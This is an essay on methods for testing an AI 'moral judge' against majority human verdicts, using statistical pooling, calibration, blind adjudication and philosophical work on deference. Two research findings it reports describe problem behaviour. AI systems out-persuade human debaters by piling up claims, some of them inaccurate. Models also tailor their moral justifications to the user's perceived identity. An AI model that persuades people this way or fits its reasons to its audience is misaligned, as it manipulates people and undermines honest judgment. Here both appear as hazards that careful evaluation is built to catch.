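Gelman and colleagues doubt that false findings are the right thing to worry about, because two true rates are almost never exactly equal. They are more concerned about getting the direction of a difference wrong. An example would be announcing that an AI moral judge beats the majority on punishment when it does worse.

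### Partial pooling

Gelman and colleagues propose estimating all the groups together in one model. A tester who ignored the differences between domains would give every domain the same score, and one who treated the domains as unrelated would estimate each from its own cases alone. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each domain's score towards the average, and moves it further when the domain has few cases. In a simple version, the estimate for domain $d$ is

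$$\tilde p_d = \frac{\hat p_d / s_d^2 + \mu / \tau^2}{1/s_d^2 + 1/\tau^2},$$

where $\hat p_d$ is the raw score, $s_d$ its standard error, $\mu$ the average over all domains and $\tau$ the spread of the true scores around that average. If the average is 88% and the spread is 5 percentage points, a raw score of 82 out of 100 becomes 84%.

Gelman (2017) prefers this to picking out a few comparisons and then correcting them. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for AI evaluations, where testers may have fewer than 20 results for an expensive task. They warn that analysts who treat every domain separately tend to overstate one model's advantage in a particular domain. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that models of this kind gave less biased estimates on question-and-answer benchmarks, but evaluators still rarely use them.

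However, partial pooling can hide a mixed record. Suppose the judge scores 95% in four domains and 60% in punishment, where the tester has only 20 cases, so the average is again 88%. If she assumes a spread of 5 points, the estimate for punishment rises from 60% to 83%, which is close to the average and hides most of the judge's weakness there. If she assumes a spread of 15 points, which is closer to the spread of the actual scores, the estimate is 70%. She can estimate the spread from the data instead, but five domains are too few to do this well. The blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) acknowledges that its calculations assume the prior and the model of the data are correct.

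Pooling two domains makes sense if success in one is evidence of success in the other. That is plausible for calves, hens and pigs, because a judge probably applies the same principle to all three. It is much less plausible for animals and punishment, where the judge may have separate prejudices. The tester could pool the subdomains within each topic but keep the topics apart, and publish the raw scores next to the pooled ones. Testing more cases would also reduce how much pooling changes a score. With 200 punishment cases, pooling would raise a raw score of 60% only to 69%, even if she assumed the smaller spread.

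### Demanding reliability in many overlapping groups

The prisoner's request belongs to several groups at once, and a tester may want the judge to be reliable in all of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues formalized this requirement as multicalibration. They had predictions about people in mind, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, but a tester can apply it to any moral judge that states its confidence.

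Say the judge gives a probability $x_i$ that the practice in case $i$ is wrong, and let $p_i^*$ be the true probability. For a group of cases $S$, let $S_v$ be the cases in $S$ to which the judge gives the probability $v$. The judge is calibrated on $S$ to within $\alpha$ if, for every $v$,

$$\left|\, v - \mathbb{E}_{i \in S_v}[p_i^*] \,\right| \le \alpha.$$

If every moral question has a right answer, the second term is the share of practices in $S_v$ that are wrong. The judge is multicalibrated over a collection of groups if it is calibrated on every group, with a small allowance for values of $v$ that few cases receive.

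For example, suppose the judge gives each of 200 practices an 80% probability of being morally wrong, and 160 of them are wrong. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 95 of the 100 practices involving animals are wrong and only 65 of the 100 involving punishment are, it is underconfident about animals and overconfident about punishment.

Checking each topic would reveal this, but it would miss some other failures. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that gives every member of a poor community the same probability of repaying, equal to the community's average. The lender is perfectly calibrated on the community, yet it treats people who would certainly repay as bad risks. A moral judge could likewise be right on average by giving every punishment a 65% probability of being wrong, but that wouldn't help anyone tell an unjust punishment from a fair one. Multicalibration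 prevents this if the collection also includes smaller groups, such as punishments of people who did nothing.

Their algorithm starts from any set of predictions, looks for a group and a value of $v$ where the predictions are off, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more. The number of labelled cases it needs grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}},$$

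where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 only triples this limit, but halving the tolerance $\alpha$ multiplies it by about 45. It is therefore much cheaper to add groups than to demand more precision. Making predictions multicalibrated also costs little or nothing in overall accuracy. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to the confidence scores of language models.

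Multicalibration avoids part of the generality problem. The tester doesn't have to decide whether the prisoner's request is really about medicine or about punishment, because the judge's stated confidence has to be right on average in both groups. But she still has to choose the groups, and listing both doesn't cover their overlap unless she lists that too. She must also know which groups each case belongs to. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) points out that no method can guarantee multicalibration without that information. This is a problem for groups defined by moral considerations, since annotators often disagree about which considerations apply.

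The larger problem is that a tester of moral judges usually has only the majority's verdicts as labels, whereas a lender eventually finds out who repaid. If she used those verdicts, the algorithm would adjust the judge to predict the majority. Suppose the judge gives several dairy practices a 90% probability of being wrong, and the majority condemns only 20% of them. The algorithm would lower the judge's figure towards 20%. If the judge was right about the calves, this would remove the leads that made it worth consulting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration does not address "unfair" data.

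### How reliable the reference is in each domain

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a tester can estimate multicalibration from imperfect labels, with an error that shrinks with more cases. But the researchers confirmed this on simulated data, where they knew how the labels went wrong.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, explain that a tester who ignores annotators' errors can mismeasure a judge's calibration. Suppose an annotator condemns 10% of acceptable practices and 70% of wrong ones, and a judge correctly gives each practice in some set an 80% probability of being wrong. The annotator will condemn 58% of them, so the judge will look overconfident by 22 percentage points even though it is perfectly calibrated. Neither collecting more cases nor taking a majority vote generally removes this bias.

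A tester who knows the annotator's error rates can correct for them, and Hanada and Futami show how to estimate those rates without true labels. She needs two annotators and two groups of cases with different shares of wrong practices. In each group, she counts how often the first annotator condemns the practice, how often the second does, and how often both do. These six counts are enough to solve for the six unknowns, which are two error rates for each annotator and the share of wrong practices in each group.

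The method assumes that both annotators do better than chance, that each has the same error rates in both groups, and that their mistakes are independent given the right answer. The last assumption is doubtful in ethics. Two people who grew up eating cheese may both overlook the same thing about calves, and the method would then overestimate their accuracy. The tester should also form both groups within one domain, because people who judge promises well may judge farming badly.

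The same agreement score can therefore mean very different things in different domains. The table shows how many of 100 cases a judge could have got right if it agreed with the majority on 82.

| Majority is right on | Judge could be right on |
|---|---|
| 98 cases | 80 to 84 |
| 90 cases | 72 to 92 |
| 75 cases | 57 to 93 |

If the majority is right on 98 cases, at most two of the 18 disagreements can be leads, so the agreement score is a good guide to the judge's accuracy. If the majority is right on only 75, all 18 could be leads or all 18 could be errors. More cases would narrow the interval around 82% but not these ranges.

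The tester will seldom know how often the majority is right, but for each domain she can publish who the annotators were, how many labelled each case, how often they agreed and whether they had an interest in the answer, as meat eaters do on farming. Their agreement gives at best an upper limit on their accuracy. Machidon and colleagues' annotators agreed on 88% of final labels, so by Xu and colleagues' square-root rule they were right at most 94% of the time on average, and possibly much less often. If she has no basis for an estimate in some domain, she should say that the majority's accuracy there is unknown. Otherwise, readers who see a score of 82% for both honesty and animals will assume that the judge is equally good at both.

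## Sorting the cases where the judge disagrees with people

To learn whether a judge's disagreements with the majority are leads or errors, the tester has to go back to the disputed cases and find out which side was right. Testing more cases won't show this.

### What the disagreements can show

The difference in accuracy between the judge and the majority, $L - E$, comes entirely from the disagreement set, since in every other case both are right or both are wrong. The tester therefore wants to know what share of the disagreements are leads:

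$$\lambda = \frac{L}{L + E}.$$

If $\lambda$ is above one half, the judge is more accurate than the majority. To estimate it for a judge that disagrees in 100 of 1,000 cases, she has to examine only those 100. She would need the other 900 to measure how often the judge is right, because the judge and the majority may share mistakes. But a council choosing between the judge and the majority would do the same thing in those 900 cases whichever it followed.

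A tester can't find $\lambda$ by assuming that the majority is right whenever the judge disagrees with it. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines two friends who start out thinking they are equally good at judging horse races, then judge a long series of them without ever learning the results. If one friend assumed in every dispute that she was 70% likely to be right, she would end up almost certain that she was the better judge, though she had only compared her opinions with her friend's. Similarly, a tester who counts every disagreement as the judge's mistake will conclude that the majority is more reliable, though she has only compared its answers with the judge's.

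Many of the disagreements will probably be cases where people were split. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared how people's and models' verdicts divided over the same dilemmas. The models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed. On the most contested dilemmas, the proportions for GPT-based models differed from people's by about 34 percentage points on average, often because the models kept giving the same verdict. The tester should record the size of the majority in each case, since contradicting 52% of annotators is much less remarkable than contradicting 95%.

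### Three tests before adjudication

Suppose she gives a judge 500 cases about animals, and it disagrees with the majority on 90. Some of the 90 will not be real moral disagreements, and she can remove those before paying anyone to adjudicate.

She first rewords each case in ten ways without changing what happens in it, and keeps the case only if the judge repeats its verdict on at least nine of them. A judge that chose between two verdicts at random would pass this test about 1% of the time, while one that gave the same verdict 95% of the time would pass about 91% of the time. Some of the versions should be in other languages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' moral judgments match people's well in some languages and poorly in others, and that changing the persona shifts them further.

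She should also reword a sample of the 410 cases where the judge agreed with the majority. An unstable judge will sometimes match the majority by chance. If she rewords only the disagreements, she will remove the leads and errors that arose by chance but keep the chance matches.

Next she looks for disagreements about facts. The judge may condemn early separation because it assumes calves suffer badly, while the annotators assume they hardly notice. She asks both sides the factual question separately, looks up the evidence, adds the answer to the case and asks for new verdicts. If the two sides now agree, they had no moral disagreement. Machidon and colleagues report a possible example, in which someone says he needn't walk the dog soon because he walked it yesterday. All three annotators rejected the excuse, but one of the GaMS models accepted it, perhaps because it underestimated how much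 exercise dogs need.

If the judge had the facts right and the majority didn't, its original verdict may still have been a lead, and the tester should record it as one. But the verdict is evidence of the judge's knowledge of calves rather than of good moral judgment.

Some disagreements will survive any amount of information. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014), Ben Sherman discusses Killoren's claim that many defenders of American slavery had the same facts as its opponents and still found it acceptable. Sherman replies that widespread misinformation about race supported slavery. Both could be partly right, and a tester in 1850 could have found out how much of the disagreement was factual by correcting the misinformation and asking the defenders again.

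The third test is to swap a morally irrelevant feature, such as the farmer's sex or the order of the options. The bias studies showed that such changes can alter a model's verdict. If the judge condemns a farm run by a man but excuses the same farm when a woman runs it, its disagreement with the majority isn't worth trying to resolve.

She should try the same swaps on a fresh group of annotators, because the majority's verdict may also depend on something irrelevant. However, both sides must accept that the swapped feature is irrelevant. For example, the judge and the majority may disagree about whether species matters in itself. If she replaced the calf with a puppy that suffers equally and rejected the majority's verdict because it changed, she would be settling that dispute by assuming that species doesn't matter.

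| Test | Cases removed | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 90 |
| Rewording | 22 | 68 |
| Correcting the facts | 17 | 51 |
| Swapping irrelevant features | 11 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but it is realistic to have few cases left. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) compared five people with 35 model configurations at detecting moralizing language, which is a different task from giving moral verdicts. At least 80% of the people took one side and at least 80% of the configurations took the other in only 12 of 150 passages. At that rate, a tester needs 500 cases to find 40 such disagreements.

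She should publish the 50 cases she removed, because users will get verdicts like those too. Before relying on her findings about the other 40, a user would have to reword his own question and check that the judge's answer stays the same.

### Blind adjudication

The 40 remaining cases go to adjudicators. Each sees the case and both verdicts, in random order and with a short argument for each, without knowing which verdict came from the machine. The blinding matters because Garcia and colleagues found that people agree less with answers they believe an AI wrote. Only seven of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues use any blinded comparison between human and machine moral judgment.

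The adjudicators also shouldn't know which verdict is the majority's, or they may defer to it. They need the option to answer that both verdicts are reasonable, since Snoswell and colleagues think this is true of most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Cases that get this answer are excluded from the estimate, because neither side has made a mistake.

Suppose that nobody uses this option, and that the adjudicators side with the judge in 26 of the 40 cases, or 65%. This isn't yet an estimate of $\lambda$, because adjudicators make mistakes. Let $q$ be the chance that they pick the better verdict, whichever side it is on. They will side with the judge in a share $q$ of the leads and a share $1 - q$ of the errors, so the share of cases in which they side with it is

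$$s = \lambda q + (1 - \lambda)(1 - q).$$

Solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{s - (1 - q)}{2q - 1}.$$

If adjudicators are right 80% of the time, then $\lambda = (0.65 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.75$, so about 30 of the 40 disagreements are leads. To check this, 80% of 30 leads is 24 and 20% of 10 errors is 2, which add up to 26, or 65% of 40.

| Assumed accuracy of adjudicators | Estimated share of leads |
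|---|---|
| 100% | 65% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 65% | 100% |
| 60% | 125% |

The estimate rises as the adjudicators get worse, because careless mistakes pull the count towards half. If poor adjudicators still favour the judge by 65% to 35%, the true balance must be more lopsided. The last row is impossible, so either the adjudicators are better than that or the count of 26 was partly luck.

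A tester could therefore flatter the judge by assuming that her adjudicators are inaccurate, so she should have to measure their accuracy. One way is to include disputes where she is sure of the answer, such as whether someone may torture a dog for fun. These are easier than the real disputes, so they will make the adjudicators look too accurate, which at least errs on the side of caution when the count favours the judge. Another way, as with annotators, is to estimate accuracy from how often two adjudicators agree when they judge every case separately. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases.

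Forty cases is also a very small sample. The 95% Wilson interval around 26 of 40 runs from 50% to 78%, and after the correction it runs from about 49% to 96%. The corrected interval just includes 50%, so the judge may be no better than the majority on these cases. With the same share in a larger sample, 104 of 160, the corrected interval would be 62% to 87%. How large the share must be before anyone should defer to the judge depends on how serious a mistake would be.

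### Adjudicators who share a prejudice

The formula assumes that adjudicators are equally good at recognising leads and errors. If they grew up with the same views about farm animals as everybody else, they will be worse at recognising leads. Suppose that 30 of the 40 disagreements are leads, but the adjudicators side with the judge in only 40% of the leads and 10% of the errors. They will side with it in 13 cases. If the tester assumes the adjudicators are right 80% of the time, she will estimate that only 21% of the disagreements are leads and reject a judge that is right in three quarters of the disagreements.

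A prejudice in the judge's favour has the opposite effect. If she recruits her adjudicators from an animal charity, they might side with the judge in 80% of the leads and 60% of the errors. With 10 leads and 30 errors, this gives $8 + 18 = 26$ cases. She would get the same count and the same estimate of 75%, when the true share of leads is 25%.

The same failure occurs when one AI model grades others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Less accurate models got marks that were too high, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. This method also marked more accurate models too low, since their correct answers counted as wrong on questions the grading model had missed. Kim and colleagues could measure these errors because their questions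 had a true answer key, and they recommend using one to calibrate any such grader, but someone testing a moral judge has no such key.

Asking adjudicators to think harder may not help. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, points out that a person raised among white supremacists may reflect as conscientiously as she can and still endorse their views, because those views shape her reflection. Such beliefs are more likely to survive reflection in more insular communities.

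Choosing adjudicators with different stakes and comparing their verdicts should help more. If dairy farmers and vegetarians both tend to side with the judge about calves, the farmers' verdicts deserve considerable weight because they go against the farmers' own interest. If only the vegetarians side with it, the tester learns little beyond which group they belong to. The comparison still won't reveal a prejudice that both groups share.

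### Persuaded or corrected?

Adjudicators who side with the judge may have recognised a better verdict or just read a more persuasive argument. The second possibility is serious. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had online participants rate their agreement with a UK policy stance, discuss it in writing with a human or AI system trying to persuade them, and then rate their agreement again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

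The AI systems seem to have out-persuaded the debaters by saying more. They wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how far people's views shifted. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with their sense that it had made things up.

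A moderate persuasive effect could invalidate the estimate. Suppose adjudicators would be right 80% of the time without persuasion, but the judge's eloquence persuades 30% of those who would otherwise have sided with the majority. They would then side with the judge in 86% of leads, where the judge is right, and 44% of errors, where the majority is right. If the 40 cases are split evenly between leads and errors, they would side with the judge in $17.2 + 8.8 = 26$ cases. A tester who corrects for the 80% accuracy but not for the persuasion would report that the judge is right in 75% of the cases, when it is right in only 50%, no more often than the majority.

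Her adjudicators would be in a better position than those participants, who talked to a single persuader instructed to change their minds. She should still keep the judge's own prose away from them. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it was still persuasive, though it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. She therefore needs to limit both sides equally. An editor could write 50 words for each verdict, and somebody should check every factual claim before the adjudicators read it. She could also have the judge argue for both verdicts, so that both benefit from its skill, though it may argue less well for the verdict it didn't give.

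Asking the adjudicators again later would also help. In the experiments, the AI systems' effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If an adjudicator still sides with the judge months later, a flood of claims is less likely to be the reason. But people forget good arguments too, so a change of mind wouldn't show that the judge was wrong.

### Looking at the reasons

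The tester can assess the quality of the judge's reasons instead of asking who is right. In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues found 27 papers that do this in some form, but nearly all rely on people's opinions of the reasoning, which brings back the problem of shared prejudice. Snoswell and colleagues would rather break a justification into steps and compare the model with human experts at each one. For the calves, one expert could check whether the judge noticed everything relevant, and another could check whether its conclusion follows.

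They also hold that a justification is valuable only if it expresses something the judge would treat as binding in similar cases. The tester can therefore check a justification against similar cases. Suppose the judge condemns the early separation of calves because it causes animals serious distress merely to make food cheaper. It should then also condemn cutting off piglets' tails without pain relief to save money. If it approves of that, either its stated reason didn't produce the verdict on the calves or it needs to explain how the two cases differ.

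Models may also fit their reasons to the audience. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that found models adapting their justifications to the identity they attributed to the user. The tester should ask for the judge's reasons twice, posing first as a dairy farmer and then as an animal campaigner, and give the reasons little weight if they change to suit the role.

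A judge's reasons are more useful for finding its errors than for confirming that it is right. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten, so a model may well leave something out. Machidon and colleagues found that in the cases about excuses, annotators cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, but models cited it much less. If a judge disagrees with people about breaking a promise and its reasons never mention the promise, it has probably made an error. But even if its reasons cover every consideration, it may have weighed them badly, as Bentham arguably did with torture.

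### When several models disagree with people in the same way

The tester could also run the 40 cases through other companies' models. Suppose two of them agree with the judge about the calves. If each model were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would agree with the judge 49% of the time when it was right and 9% when it was wrong. If she had thought a lead and an error equally likely beforehand, she should now be about 84% confident that the disagreement is a lead.

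But models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that paper's questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

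*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports something similar for forecasts, where a model can be wrong by any amount. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1–0.3. By the standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, three models with that correlation are worth

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2$$

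independent ones.

Nobody can calculate this for moral verdicts without knowing which of them are wrong. But Machidon and colleagues found that the three commercial models agreed with one another on 91.2% of verdicts, slightly more than they agreed with the human majority or than the annotators agreed among themselves. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes such similarity to companies building models with similar designs, the same basic training objective and overlapping fine-tuning methods.

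If the other two models would both side with the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, their support should raise the tester's confidence in its verdict only from 50% to 57%. She might give their agreement more weight when all three models reject an opinion that is common in their training text, since they can't simply have copied their answer from there. But their makers may all have trained them to avoid endorsing harm, in which case they would condemn the dairy farm whether or not it deserved it.

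A single misleading cue in a case could have the same effect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the wrong answers two models share with how often other models give those answers, because some wrong answers are common to nearly all models. The stolen car at the toll booth may have been such a cue.

Disagreement between models is more informative. If only the judge reaches its verdict, while models with much the same training give the majority's answer, the tester has some reason to suspect a quirk in the judge.

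### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to find cases where the majority is wrong by also asking people to predict how others will answer. The method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" gets more votes than predicted, and the method picks it.

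Prelec and colleagues use two possible worlds to explain why this works. Suppose that 90% of people would answer "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. People know these figures but not which world they are in, so their average prediction is between 60% and 90%. If 60% actually answer "yes", that is less than predicted, so the answer is "no", even though most people said "yes".

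In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, where it cut errors by 48%, compared with only 14% on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues suggest that it could also handle questions whose answers nobody can check, such as disputes about law or history.

A tester could ask annotators whether it is wrong to separate calves from their mothers at birth, and what share of other people will say so. If 35% call it wrong and the average prediction is 20%, the method favors the judge's answer over the majority's. This would make sense if the 35% include people who have worked on dairy farms and heard the cows calling for their calves, because they have evidence that they know others lack.

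But a minority can also be larger than expected because its members keep quiet. Suppose 30% of people approve of evicting a thief's whole family, but most of them are ashamed to say so in public, and people predict on average that only 15% approve. The method would pick eviction as the right answer. None of the 490 questions was about something people are ashamed to believe.

The method also depends on somebody having the relevant evidence. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that its results are limited by the information and competence of the people who answer. If a prejudice is so common that almost no one sees past it, there may be no informed minority to find. But the method needs few resources and doesn't rely on the adjudicators or on other models, so the tester could use it to decide which disagreements to examine most carefully.

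### Can a tester dismiss a judge that is wrong about everything nearby?

Suppose the judge also condemns egg farming, fishing and zoos, and the tester thinks it is wrong about all of them. She may feel entitled to ignore its verdict on calves. Elga offers an argument that seems to support her.

He defends the equal weight view. When you and an adviser disagree, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand if asked how likely you were to be right in a disagreement with them. That estimate has to leave out your reasoning about the disputed question. If you would have said 50%, the adviser is your peer, and you should now be only 50% confident.

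This seems to require us to suspend judgment on every controversial question, since we all know clever people who disagree with us. Elga replies with the example of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as likely as she is to get it right. However clever Beth is, she isn't Ann's peer on this question, so Ann needn't move halfway towards her view.

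A judge ahead of its time will often be in Beth's position, because one insight tends to affect many verdicts. If animals' suffering matters as much as ours, most people are wrong about eggs and fishing as well as calves. The more consistently a judge applied that insight, the more related questions it would seem to get wrong, and the easier it would be to dismiss, as Bentham's neighbours could have dismissed him.

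Elga's conclusion is a little weaker than that. He thinks that if Ann and Beth agreed on most of their politics and differed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might well have to count Beth as a peer, or nearly one. Similarly, if a judge shares the tester's views on honesty, promises, pets and cruelty, and differs from her only about farming, she may have to count it as a peer, or nearly one.

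When the disagreement is deeper, someone might object that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about the allied questions. Elga answers that if Ann set them all aside, she would lose so much of her outlook that there would be no fact about what she thought of Beth's judgment, and the equal weight view would give her no guidance. Ann therefore doesn't have to suspend judgment, but this doesn't show that Beth is wrong, and Beth could say the same about Ann. The tester may keep her opinion about the calves on these grounds, but she can't publish this reasoning as evidence that the judge is unreliable.

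She can't treat every dissenter as a peer either. Sherman notes that if he gave the moral judgment of everyone in the world the same weight as his own, he would have to become unsure whether women should be treated as men's equals. He looks for better grounds to discount people, such as their relying on false information or bad arguments, or having a financial interest in the answer. McGrath doubts that we can identify moral experts, but accepts that the abolitionists could discount slavery's defenders partly because so many of them had money at stake.

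The tester can check for these faults without first deciding who is right about calves. Elga's view also allows for them. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you disagree with her on a hot day, you may be more confident that the mistake is hers. Similarly, the tester may discount a judge that changes its verdict when she changes the farmer's sex, or a majority that has the facts about calves wrong.

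If she finds no such fault, the disagreement should still bother her. Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, argues that when a trustworthy person still disagrees after we have rechecked our reasoning, that alone is a reason to doubt ourselves, because we rechecked it with the same fallible judgment. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* adds that people who easily dismiss a dissenter lose a chance to correct their mistakes. It is harder to say whether an AI judge deserves that kind of trust than whether a person does. But if its verdicts on farming pass all three tests, and adjudicators with no stake in farming still tend to side with it, the tester shouldn't record those verdicts as errors just because she and most other people disagree.

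## What it means to defer to a judge only in part

Suppose the adjudicators have sided with the judge on farming but not on punishment, and a town council has to decide how to use the judge's verdicts. The council could limit the scope of its deference by adopting the verdicts on farming and ignoring the rest. Or it could limit the strength of its deference by counting the judge as one vote on every question. If the council has four members, the judge's vote would then be decisive only when they split two to two.

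Limiting only the strength of deference does little to solve the problem of a mixed record. Judge C's 50 leads were all on animals and its 50 errors were all on punishment. If the council tossed a coin in each dispute and followed Judge C on heads, it could expect to correct 25 mistakes about animals and make 25 new ones about punishment, leaving it right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the same as without the judge. To benefit from Judge C, the council has to limit the scope of its deference. Limits on strength are useful within a domain where the judge is usually right but sometimes wrong.

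### Authority over one subject at a time

In *The Problem of Authority: Revisiting the Service Conception*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. In his view, an authority has to serve the people who follow it. Under his main test, the normal justification thesis, a person counts as an authority over you if you would act more in line with the reasons you already have by letting that person's commands guide you than if you didn't.

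This means a judge's authority can vary with the subject and with the person deferring, so nobody has to settle whether the judge is a moral authority in general. A judge could have authority over most of the council about calves but none about evictions. Even about calves, it might have no authority over a vet who has thought about them for twenty years.

Even when an authority is the better judge, Raz's account also requires that followers be able to form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate, a condition Placani discusses in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. An AI judge might be wiser than anyone about fish, but if nobody has tested it on fish, the council has no justification for following it there.

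People often defer to someone on one subject at a time. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, says we all know someone more reliable than we are in some "department of morality". He imagines a man whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The man's flat is tiny, and he can't tell whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. The man asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, and she says a friend's couch would be perfectly good. He accepts her answer because he trusts her about generosity, and he needn't think her wise about anything else.

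Karen Jones (1999), in *Reply to Wiland*, defends a harder example of her own. As Wiland (1999) retells it, a man called Peter lived for two years in a cooperative house where every member had to approve any newcomer. Several times, other members rejected male candidates they considered sexist. Peter was firmly against sexism and racism but bad at recognising them, and he often couldn't see what the others objected to. He thought it irresponsible just to trust them, so he moved out. Jones thinks he should have accepted the women's judgment.

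Peter had some evidence that the women were reliable. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) quotes a passage in which Jones says Peter could sometimes see that a subtle case was sexist once somebody explained the reasons. Each time, he learned that the women had noticed something real that he had missed. He could also guess why they were better at recognizing sexism, since they had presumably experienced it themselves. A council has no equally simple explanation of why a language model should be good at judging farms, so it needs a longer record before trusting one.

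Wiland doubts that Peter would be borrowing a moral judgment at all. Perhaps the women only tell him that a candidate treats men and women differently, and Peter then applies his own principle against doing so. He would then be relying on them only for facts, which hardly anyone objects to. Jones answers that almost all our norms for dealing with one another depend on gender, so a general presumption against treating the sexes differently can't pick out the sexist cases. Her answer is convincing for subtle cases, where Peter may have heard every word the candidate said and still not see what was wrong.

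### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Once the council has decided that the judge is worth following on farms, it has to decide what to do with its own opinions about farms. Raz thought that an authority's directive should displace some of the follower's reasons. He writes that the directive is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons", in a passage Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds a similar view about beliefs. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines what that view would mean for AI systems that are more reliable than their users.

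Its main support is the track-record argument. Suppose the judge is right on 90 of 100 questions about farms and the council on 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the judge will be right on 27 of those. If the council always follows the judge, it gets 90 right. If it overrules the judge in half of the disputes, chosen at random, it gets 80 right. Even a council that overrules the judge only when it feels sure will get fewer than 90 right, unless it feels sure mainly when the judge is wrong.

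Lange still thinks the replacement view is dangerous. A system with a good record can look infallible, so users may assume it has already considered whatever they know. If a doctor drops her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained diagnosis, she has nothing left to check it against. Lackey objects that the view can trap people in a corrupt community, because they have given up the reasons that might have led them to doubt its authorities. She and Lange prefer to add the authority's verdict to one's other evidence and weight it heavily.

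Lange lists four circumstances in which a user should withhold deference or reconsider it. His examples come mostly from medicine and finance, but all four circumstances apply to a moral judge.

| Reason to withhold deference | Example for a judge tested on farms |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the tested domain | Someone asks it about evictions |
| The system has a systematic bias or recurring errors | It answers "no" to both forms of a question |
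| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | A well-tested rival model excuses the farm |
| The user has evidence the system probably didn't consider | This farm returns the calves after a day |

Otherwise, the user defers. Lange says that, on his view, people weigh the system's output against their own reasons, but his rule is closer to letting the output replace those reasons, with exceptions. The rule specifies when the council should stop following the judge, but not how much weight to give a verdict when the council is in doubt.

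For a judge with a known bias, the weight given to a verdict should depend on which way it goes. The judge that condemns 90% of wrong practices and 30% of acceptable ones is biased towards condemning, since it wrongly condemns three times as often as it wrongly excuses. If the council starts out undecided, a condemnation should raise its estimate that the practice is wrong from 50% to 75%, but if the judge excuses the practice, the estimate should fall to 12.5%. The judge's approval is the stronger evidence because it rarely approves of a wrong practice. A council that replaced its own view with the verdict would ignore this difference.

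The added-evidence view therefore suits a biased judge better, but it is easy to apply badly. Suppose a councillor remembers that cows call for their missing calves and adds this to the judge's condemnation. If the judge had already taken it into account, the councillor is counting it twice. People can also nearly always think of some "new evidence" against a verdict they dislike, and then the track-record argument applies to them.

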